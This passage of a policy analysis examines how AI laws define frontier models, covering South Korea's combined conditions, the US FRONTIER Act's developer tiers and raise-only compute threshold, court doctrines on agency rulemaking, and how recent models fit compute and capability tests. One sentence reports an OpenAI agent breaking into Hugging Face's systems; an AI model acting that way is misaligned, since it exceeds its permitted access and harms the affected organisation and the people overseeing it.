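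Whether a law joins its conditions with "and" or "or" can matter more than the conditions themselves, because adding a condition can only shrink the category in the first case and only enlarge it in the second. Suppose 40 large models are on the market, of which 12 exceed 10^26 FLOP, 8 use the most advanced technology and 10 pose a serious risk. A law that requires all three conditions covers at most 8 models, since only 8 meet the technology condition, and possibly none. A law that requires any one of them covers at least 12 models and possibly as many as 30. If the conditions were unrelated, the first law would cover fewer than one model on average and the second about 23. In reality the conditions overlap, since large models tend to be advanced, so the true difference would be smaller.

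The Korean approach has an advantage over a threshold based only on compute. Once ordinary models exceed 10^26 FLOP, its condition on advanced technology will exclude most of them without a change to the decree. The government is also less likely to burden a large but harmless model, such as one that only forecasts the weather.

The disadvantage is that a dangerous model falls outside the category if it fails any one condition. A very efficient model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP is excluded even if it is the best in the world and can help someone make a weapon. A model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP may leave the category when its technology becomes outdated, however dangerous it remains. Because a regulator has to establish all three conditions, a company only has to cast doubt on one.

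The conditions also make it harder for a company to classify its own model in advance, because it may not know whether its technology will still be among the most advanced at release or how the ministry will judge the risk. This uncertainty does limited harm because the penalties are small. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

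When the Act took effect, the ministry reportedly knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met the conditions, although outside estimates already put a few American models above 10^26 FLOP. Either the ministry did not rely on those estimates or it thought the models failed one of the other conditions. In the first case, a company that published its training compute could bring its model closer to regulation, while a rival that kept its figure secret would go unregulated.

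The South Korean government can change the compute level or the other conditions by amending the decree, without a vote in the National Assembly. It could therefore change the level much more easily than California can.

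## The FRONTIER Act and who may change the threshold

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set a federal threshold of 10^26 FLOP and let an official raise it but not lower it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. The name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting.

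The pair had already released a broader draft, and the bill introduces one part of it as legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research. It would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

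The House sent the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in early September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up that month and to add rules on containing models, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

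### Three tiers of developer

The bill defines a frontier model almost exactly as California does, and the June draft used the same threshold. The bill and the draft sort the companies differently.

| Tier | June draft: revenue in the previous calendar year | July bill: totals over the previous 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than $50 million | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
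| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

Under both texts, a company must also have trained, or started training, a frontier model. Four hypothetical companies, each with a model trained on 2×10^26 FLOP, illustrate how much the change matters.

| Company | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up with no revenue that has spent $3 billion on AI in three years | Not covered | Frontier developer |
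| A start-up with revenue of $40 million a year that has spent $2 billion in three years | Not covered | Large |
| A retailer with revenue of $10 billion a year that has spent $200 million in three years | Large | Frontier developer |
| A technology company with revenue of $100 billion a year that has spent $40 billion in three years | Large | Very large |

Under the draft, a rich laboratory with no products to sell could have trained the world's most capable model without any of the duties of a frontier developer. The bill applies the basic duties to such a laboratory. It also reduces the burden on the retailer, which has plenty of money but has barely entered the AI business.

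| Duty | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of its release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | Yes | Yes |
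| Register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise the risks of internal use for the department, normally every three months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retain a licensed verification organisation | No | No | Yes |

The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The verification organisation judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, and reports at least every six months. Its standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to judgment.

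California's law imposes civil penalties only on large developers. The federal bill would let the government seek up to $1 million a day for each violation from any frontier developer, including one with no revenue.

The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order extends to later models trained largely on the dangerous model's outputs. It mainly binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not stop an unconnected company that had already copied the model's abilities. Although these emergency orders can cover distilled models, the bill, like the laws of California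 and New York, has no rule for them in its definition of a frontier model.

### A threshold that can only go up

Under section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review them, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation and affects only later obligations.

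The bill gives no power to lower a threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also mentions only increases, so the omission is probably deliberate. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its threshold.

The bill's instructions for setting thresholds fit badly with the rule that the Under Secretary may only raise the compute threshold. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest. The factors to consider include better algorithms, better hardware, the cost of training and inflation. Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise the compute threshold, because more companies can then afford 10^26 FLOP. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model then needs less compute. If the Under Secretary concluded that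 the right level was 3×10^25 FLOP, they could not lower the threshold to it, even though the bill requires them to follow that conclusion.

Suppose that in January 2027 the first model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon takes 5×10^26 FLOP to train, and that the compute needed for this ability falls to a third each year. After t years it takes

C(t) = 5×10^26 ÷ 3^t

The first model is well above the threshold, so its developer has to report on it, and the government learns of the danger. After about 18 months, C(t), the compute needed to train an equally dangerous model, drops below 10^26 FLOP, and another company could then build one without being a frontier developer. Raising the threshold would shorten this period. The table also gives the result for slower progress, using the Reason Foundation's estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months.

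| Threshold | Compute needed falls to a third each year | Compute needed halves every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 18 months of coverage | 37 months |
| 3×10^26 FLOP | 6 months | 12 months |

Once a model below the threshold has the ability, the government has few options under the bill. The Under Secretary can't lower the number. The Secretary can't issue an emergency order, because that power applies only to frontier models. Even a very large developer would not have to include that model in its framework, which covers only frontier models. Congress would have to pass another law, or officials would have to rely on some other statute.

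It is unclear whether a state could step in. The bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California's yearly review of its definitions would then matter little, since the state could no longer enforce most of the duties that depend on them.

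The clause refers to "an AI model", with no minimum compute, so it seems to block state rules for smaller models too. However, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier model. A state could argue that smaller models therefore cannot present catastrophic risks, and that it can still require transparency about them. This argument is harder to make against the part on incident reporting, which covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model.

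The same definition makes the Under Secretary's instructions circular. The threshold is supposed to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, but under the definition only a model above the threshold can present that risk. Read literally, the definition means that a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP would pose no catastrophic risk even if it could help someone release a nerve agent. A court would probably disregard the circularity and focus on the harms that the definition lists, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The wording would be easy to fix before the bill passes.

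There is a reasonable case for allowing only increases. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the aim as oversight of "the largest developers and most advanced models". Those models will use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover ordinary ones, as the supercomputer limits did until presidents raised them. A company that trains with 5×10^25 FLOP can also plan knowing that no official can lower the threshold to cover it. Elected legislators would have to vote to extend regulation to smaller companies.

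The weakness of this argument is that the two possible mistakes are not equally easy to correct. If the threshold is too low, the Under Secretary can raise it, and some companies write unnecessary reports in the meantime. If it is too high, the public has to wait for Congress to lower it. The bill doesn't make clear whether the Under Secretary could undo a mistaken increase. Agencies can normally repeal their own regulations, which would restore the original 10^26, but a company that the repeal brought back under the law would argue that the repeal was itself a decrease, which the Under Secretary has no power to make.

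### Testing the company instead of the model

The higher tiers of the FRONTIER Act depend on developer thresholds. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for such thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They wrote that frontier regulation should focus on the large companies that develop the most powerful models, and that a company's spending on AI research and development could trigger this regulation.

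Many risks depend on how a company behaves, whichever model is involved. Its security team may fail to stop a thief from copying a model, or its engineers may give an unfinished system too much access to internal computers. Regulators already supervise banks as institutions instead of approving every loan. A spending test also works better when techniques change. If more of a model's capability comes from reasoning at the time of use and less from initial training, training compute becomes a worse guide to capability, but the leading companies still spend billions. Small companies and universities can also be fairly sure that the rules do not apply to them.

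The bill relies partly on company tests, but they apply only after a company has trained or started training a model above 10^26 FLOP. A company that spent $6 billion in three years on twenty models of 8×10^25 FLOP each would have no duties under the bill, although it would probably be among the first companies covered by a test based on spending alone.

The objection to developer thresholds is that companies without large budgets can also build dangerous models. If a firm with revenue of $10 million a year and total AI spending of $300 million trains a model with 1.5×10^26 FLOP, it has to publish a report and disclose incidents. It needs no framework, audit or verification, even if its model is the most capable in the world. If better methods let it match that performance with 6×10^25 FLOP, it has no duties. As dangerous abilities get cheaper to develop, their developers would tend to fall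 first into the lowest tier and then outside the law's scope.

Supporters can reply that the largest spenders will usually discover a dangerous ability first, so regulating them gives everyone else some warning. In the example of the biological weapon, the warning lasts about 18 months. That helps if the government uses the time to prepare, for example by tightening controls on synthetic DNA sales, but it does not make the cheaper model safe when it arrives. A developer threshold therefore seems a good way to decide who should pay for expensive audits, but a poor way to decide which models need any scrutiny. The bill's basic tier largely reflects this distinction because it has no minimum revenue or spending, but its weakness is that it still relies on a compute threshold.

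Requiring both revenue and spending creates another gap. A laboratory that has spent $12 billion but has less than $50 million in revenue remains in the lowest tier. It could afford an auditor, so it doesn't need the protection that the revenue condition is presumably meant to give young companies.

The bill also leaves unclear how to count some spending. It includes money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company's accountants treat it, so a company can't avoid the threshold by spreading a cost over many years in its accounts. But if a company builds a data centre for $4 billion and uses half its capacity for training and half for serving customers, the bill doesn't specify whether it has spent $4 billion, $2 billion or less on development.

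A company's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates. Otherwise, a corporate group could split itself up to stay below the thresholds. But the definition of an affiliate appears to contain a mistake, because it covers control "through an intermediary" and doesn't mention direct control. Suppose a group with revenue of $50 billion puts its AI laboratory into a directly owned subsidiary that has no sales. On a literal reading, the parent is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count and the laboratory stays in the lowest tier whatever it spends. The June draft had the same wording. A court might correct such an obvious slip, but the drafters could fix it more reliably by adding the words "directly or".

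A company's position in the higher tiers can also change each month, because the bill requires the 36-month totals to be recalculated on the first day. A laboratory that spends heavily for two years and then cuts back can leave the large tier while millions of people still use its model. It remains a frontier developer unless the Under Secretary raises the compute threshold above the compute used for its largest model.

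### How an agency changes a definition

The bill requires the Under Secretary to follow notice and comment, the ordinary American procedure for making regulations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the steps. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, gives the public time to comment, responds to the comments and publishes a final version, which normally takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later.

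Regulations with large economic effects also go to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which weighs their costs and benefits and coordinates with other agencies. This review typically adds several months. A change in who counts as a frontier developer could well be significant enough to need it.

An agency can skip some rulemaking procedure for "good cause", when following it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain AI chips to China. But section 3(f) of the bill itself sets the 180-day wait, and the bill has no exception for emergencies.

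Suppose better training methods appear just after a review, the Under Secretary waits two years for the next one, and writing the regulation takes a year. With the 180 days, the new threshold takes effect about three and a half years after the methods appeared. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it will have fallen almost fiftyfold by then. A delay in raising the threshold means some unnecessary paperwork for companies, but a power to lower it would need a faster procedure to be of much use.

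### What the courts would ask

An agency's update can also fail in court. The energy statute required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards and testing requirements for "small electric motors", but did not expressly require it to refine the definition of that term. The department still won a 2011 dispute over the definition, because courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute.

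Since *Loper Bright*, courts give weight to an agency's reading of a statute only to the extent that they find it persuasive. The department could still argue that Congress implicitly gave it the power to define the motors by telling it to regulate them. LawAI thinks this argument would probably be less likely to succeed than the one that won in 2011.

Parts of the FRONTIER Act would be safe from this kind of challenge, because the bill expressly directs the Under Secretary to write criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification" and allows increases in the thresholds. Other terms are open to challenge, like the small motor. A foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", but the bill doesn't give the Under Secretary power to decide what is broad. If a company trained a model on ten million chemistry papers and a regulation classed that data set as broad, the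 company could ask a court to disagree. The bill also doesn't specify whether compute used to produce synthetic training data counts towards 10^26. A regulation that counted it could bring several companies under the Act, and each would have a reason to sue.

Congress can avoid most of these disputes by granting the power explicitly, but two other doctrines limit how broad the grant can be. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give an agency its power to legislate. A statute passes the test if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. The Court kept to that test in 2025, when it upheld a telephone subsidy in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Some justices prefer a stricter rule. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Congress must make the policy decisions itself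 and leave agencies only the details. The instructions in section 3(f) would almost certainly satisfy the present test. A bare instruction to "define frontier model" might fail Gorsuch's test if large obligations depended on it.

The major questions doctrine affects how courts read a statute but does not invalidate it. An agency that claims power over a matter of great "economic or political significance" must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants.

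LawAI gives a hypothetical example of how this could happen with AI. Congress lets the Commerce Department define frontier models and update the definition as needed, and the department uses a compute threshold. Ten years later, a new kind of system reaches the frontier with very little compute, so the department adds a capabilities test. A sceptical court could hold that Congress had never clearly approved licensing on such a different basis, even though the statute directed the department to keep the definition up to date. A court could also reject such a change under a narrower grant, because a power to adjust a compute figure does not obviously include a power to stop using compute.

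These doctrines make it easier to understand a power to raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it frees companies from obligations, so the companies with the most money for lawyers have little reason to challenge the change. Lowering it to cover two hundred new companies would invite the argument that succeeded against the EPA. There is no evidence that Obernolte and Trahan chose the one-way power for this reason, and the aim of protecting small companies is enough to explain it.

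### Wording that would protect an update

A clause for the FRONTIER Act that grants the power explicitly, as LawAI advises, could have four parts, each aimed at a different problem.

| Possible wording | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| The Under Secretary shall define "frontier model" by regulation and keep the definition up to date | A court that, after *Loper Bright*, finds no power to define the term |
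| The Under Secretary may raise, lower or replace the compute threshold, including with a test of capabilities | A finding that Congress never clearly approved so large a change |
| The definition shall cover foundation models that could materially contribute to the harms listed in this Act, whatever compute trained them | A claim that Congress gave no guidance, and the circular definition of catastrophic risk |
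| If a model outside the definition shows such an ability, the Under Secretary may issue a temporary rule at once, which lapses after a year | A change that arrives years too late |

The fourth part is possible because Congress created the notice-and-comment process and can shorten it, set deadlines for it or waive it for particular rules. Congress can also exempt a rule from White House review. Comments often improve a regulation, so the temporary rule should lapse unless the agency completes the normal procedure first.

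Explicit wording would not stop a company from arguing that the Under Secretary had ignored evidence or acted unreasonably, and a court hostile to regulation might find even the second part too vague. Faulty cross-references could also invite a challenge. The text that the sponsors posted numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them by letter, so the power to raise the compute threshold applies to a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. The meaning is clear enough, because l is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is of a frontier model, but a company with $1 million a day at stake might still argue that the power has no effect.

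A stronger objection is that such a clause would give one appointed official control over which companies the law covers. Small developers would have reason to worry, particularly since the bill does not require the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary. A limit could answer part of this concern. If the Under Secretary could lower the threshold no further than 10^25 FLOP, a university training a model with 10^24 FLOP would know that only Congress could regulate it. In the biological weapon example, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the dangerous models for about three and a half years instead of 18 months.

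## Which real models the definitions catch and miss

The definitions so far supply five tests for real models: the Senate bill's trillion parameters, the EU's 10^25 FLOP, the American 10^26 FLOP, the "match or exceed" comparison of 2023 and the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule. The last two need a measure of capability. Epoch AI, which also estimates training compute, publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmark results into one score. GPT-5 scores 150.

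The table lists eight models released from March 2023 to November 2026. Their rankings at release are mostly based on scores from September 2026, so nobody had these exact figures when the models came out.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Place at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Unconfirmed, perhaps 1.8 trillion | 2.1×10^25 | 126 | First |
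| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 3.8×10^25 | 129 | Second, 1 point behind |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Unconfirmed | 6.4×10^25, later above 10^26 | 138 | Fifth, 5 points behind |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Unconfirmed | 5×10^26 | 147 | Third, 0.6 points behind |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | About 9.7×10^24 | 149 | About 25th, 12 points behind |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | No figure | 157 | Eighth, 5 points behind |
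| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Unconfirmed | 9.4×10^26 | 166 | First |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Unconfirmed | No figure | 174 | First |

DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are Chinese open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters. The compute figure for V4-Pro comes from the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives V4-Pro 49 billion active parameters, and The Decoder reports 33 trillion training tokens, so the calculation is 6 × 4.9×10^10 × 3.3×10^13. The other figures are Epoch AI's estimates. According to Our World in Data, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is the highest in Epoch AI's database.

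| Model | Over a trillion parameters | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Matches or exceeds the best | 12-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Probably | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes | Just under | No | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No | Yes |
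| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The trillion-parameter clause is easy to apply only to open-weight models, because anyone can download them and count their parameters. The two models that clearly meet it were both behind the leading models at release. If only active parameters counted, both would fall far below the threshold.

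The 10^25 threshold still covers GPT-4, which is now 48 points below the record. V4-Pro falls just below the threshold, though it scores 23 points higher than GPT-4.

### Best of the day, or better than last year's best

The two tests that compare models with each other differ more in what they cover than the two compute thresholds do. Epoch AI lists 17 models released between 1 July and 13 August 2026. A law with a strict "match or exceed" test would have covered none of them, because none matched the leader, Claude Fable 5, but a law with the 12-month rule would have covered the 16 that beat the best model that had been out for a year.

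Some of the failures under "match or exceed" are probably noise. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4 missed the top score by a point or less, well within the index's margin of error. Including models within five points of the top score would add both, but would still exclude GPT-4.5 and Kimi K3 by less than a fifth of a point each.

The leading model also changes quickly. From December 2025 to June 2026, four models in a row set a record on the index, and each held it for 28 to 56 days. A company that had to reclassify its model whenever a rival released a better one would have little time to do so before the lead changed again.

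The 12-month rule lets models qualify for longer, but how much longer depends on how fast AI is progressing. The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. A new model can therefore be up to about 14 points behind the leader and still beat the best model from a year earlier, which is how V4-Pro qualified. It stopped qualifying in August 2026, less than four months after its release, because GPT-5 had by then been out for a year.

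Which model is best also depends on the test. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra had the top overall score but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced Fable 5.2's record of 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists those two models as the top two on the index. Two weeks after the record, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. A regulator that had to name the most advanced model in late November could have defended choosing either Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

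### Models with no public compute figure

About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI considers notable have no compute figure, according to Our World in Data, and many of those are the newest leading models. Claude Fable 5.2, the best-scoring model in the table, has no figure, so outsiders cannot say whether its compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes narrow the range. The model summary in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters but no training tokens. At that size, the model would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and 160 trillion to reach 10^26. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for the previous model. If K3 used as many tokens as V4-Pro, its compute would be about 2×10^25 FLOP, over the European threshold but only about a fifth of the American one.

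Where a company publishes nothing useful, researchers have to infer compute from a leak, the size of a data centre or the model's benchmark scores. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's "confident" estimates should have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true figure, its "likely" estimates within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" estimates within a factor of 31. For a model with a confident estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3×10^25 to 3×10^26.

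Epoch AI infers some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5×10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9×10^24, so a regulator relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. The method is also somewhat circular, because legislators use compute as a proxy for capability and researchers then infer the compute from capability.

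In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4×10^25 FLOP and marked the estimate as low-precision. By May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI counted it among three models above 10^26. Anyone relying on the public estimates would have first placed GPT-4.5 below the American threshold and later above it, although the model was the same.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all the compute rules it examined rely on figures that developers report themselves. None of the jurisdictions has an independent technical way to check that a figure is accurate, or that a company has disclosed every relevant training run. A regulator can demand documents, but it first needs a reason to suspect a particular company. If an outside group's estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the group can't tell whether a developer is at 8×10^25 FLOP and has no duties in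 California, or is at 1.2×10^26 and has them.

The rules are easiest to check against the companies that publish the most. DeepSeek's figures let anyone calculate that V4-Pro is 3%, or 3×10^23 FLOP, short of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. That gap is so small that the calculation probably doesn't settle whether the model is in the category. The EU also counts later training and the compute for private synthetic data, and The Decoder reports that DeepSeek used in-house distillation.

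### How many models the fixed thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning's forecast, published in April 2025, starts with all the computing power the world uses for AI. Training compute in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, whereas another forecaster expected 3.4-fold growth. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which comes to about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40% of the total computing power would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest would go to answering users, running experiments and other work.

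The next step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 the known models used 1.35×10^26 FLOP between them, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5×10^25. Models that used at least a tenth as much compute as Gemini Ultra accounted for 90% of the total, and those that used between a hundredth and a tenth as much accounted for about 9%. Earlier years had a similar pattern, so Kumar and Manning assumed it would continue. They also assumed the largest run would take between 5% and 50% of each year's total.

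Their program draws models at random from each size band until it has used up that band's compute, then counts how many exceed each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times. The table gives the median count, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | Above 10^27 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
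|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above the fixed thresholds grows by more each year. The number near the largest run stays flat, largely because the method assumes that every year's compute follows the same pattern relative to the largest run. Under that assumption, a bigger industry trains bigger models but not necessarily more of them near the top. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, which gives the assumption some support.

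Kumar and Manning also ran their model on those four years, and every observed count fell within the 90% interval. This is a fairly weak test because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023.

The forecast for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI had found 33 such models by mid-2025, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. There seems to be no newer public count. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that companies released about two such models a month in 2024. At that pace, the total would now be a little under 70, not far from the forecast's median of 77.

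The forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks too high. It was for 12 to 38 models by the end of 2026, but public estimates put only three above the threshold in May. GPT-6 Astra has since joined them. According to Our World in Data, the seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, so there may be a few more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecast about 30 by the start of 2027, and about 10 even in its conservative scenario.

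Missing data must explain part of the gap, because the models without figures are often the ones most likely to be large. But companies also seem to have scaled up more slowly than the forecasters expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, and OpenAI needed them to serve users and run experiments. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. A regulator preparing for dozens of American frontier models in 2026 would therefore have hired too many staff, which is a less serious mistake than hiring too few.

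### A threshold tied to the largest run

A frontier-connected threshold would avoid the growing totals. If L is the largest training run to date and k the permitted distance in orders of magnitude, the cut-off is

T = L ÷ 10^k

Until GPT-6 Astra came out, Grok 4 had the largest training run with a public estimate, about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Kumar and Manning counted models at three distances from the largest run.

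| Distance k | Cut-off for a largest run of 5×10^26 FLOP | Forecast of new models a year (median) | Models in the table with enough compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6×10^26 FLOP | 6–8 | Grok 4 |
| 1 | 5×10^25 FLOP | 14–16 | Grok 4, GPT-4.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.6×10^25 FLOP | 20–24 | Grok 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4, perhaps Kimi K3 |

Developers would need to know the cut-off in advance. Kumar and Manning suggest a regulator could fix it for three months at a time, based on the largest run at the start of the period. The regulator would also cover anything larger that appears during that period. With k = 1, GPT-6 Astra's 9.4×10^26 FLOP would have raised the cut-off to 9.4×10^25 at the start of the next period. A new model with 6.4×10^25 FLOP, the older estimate for GPT-4.5, would then have fallen outside the category.

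The rule depends on knowing L. Suppose a company secretly completes a run of 3×10^27 FLOP while the largest public one is 5×10^26. The cut-off should be 3×10^26, but the regulator keeps it at 5×10^25. Some smaller developers then write reports that the law was not meant to require, which is an acceptable mistake. More seriously, the regulator doesn't know about the secret model, which is above any cut-off the rule could set.

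An exaggerated figure raises the cut-off. Transformer reports that some people thought xAI might have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. With k = 1, the first figure gives a cut-off of 10^26 and the second gives 10^25. A company could therefore exempt its smaller rivals, or its own next release, from regulation by overstating the size of an old run.

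The regulator could collect the figures in confidence, but publishing the cut-off would reveal the size of the largest run, which is ten times the cut-off. If the regulator rounded the cut-off to 10^25, 3×10^25, 10^26 and so on, rivals would learn the run's size only to within a factor of about three, and they can probably guess it that closely anyway.

The size of the largest training run to date can't fall, even if companies start using less compute to train new models. Suppose the record stays at 5×10^26 FLOP and better methods let every leading company train its next model with 4×10^25. Even if each of these models was better than the record-holder, all of them would fall below the cut-off of 5×10^25, and the law would cover no new models.

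A drafter could base the cut-off on the largest run of the past twelve months instead. If that run used 4×10^25 FLOP, the cut-off would drop to 4×10^24 and cover the new leaders. It would also cover any start-up that trained a model with 5×10^24 FLOP, an amount far below the previous year's cut-off, so a company could become regulated because the leaders had become more efficient.

### Why compute and capability come apart

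The models in the table with higher scores were not always trained with more compute. V4-Pro, released nine months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with about one-fiftieth of the training compute. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 3×10^24 FLOP. It scored 141, 14 points higher than GPT-4, with a seventh of the compute. It also scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 with less than a twentieth of the compute, though that difference in scores is within the margin of error.

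Anthropic said in December 2026 that its recent models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP and that "in many cases they used considerably less" (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong). An Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure included the later stages of training. The statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. A commenter noted that the largest ones, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more.

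If Anthropic counts compute the way California's law does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under that law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the compute threshold. But several duties, such as publishing a summary of risk assessments, apply only to frontier models, so the company would not owe them for most of its releases.

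Better algorithms are one reason for the gap. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that algorithmic progress makes compute about 2.8 times as effective each year. GenAI Assembling reports that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, so matching K2 would take roughly 40% of the original compute.

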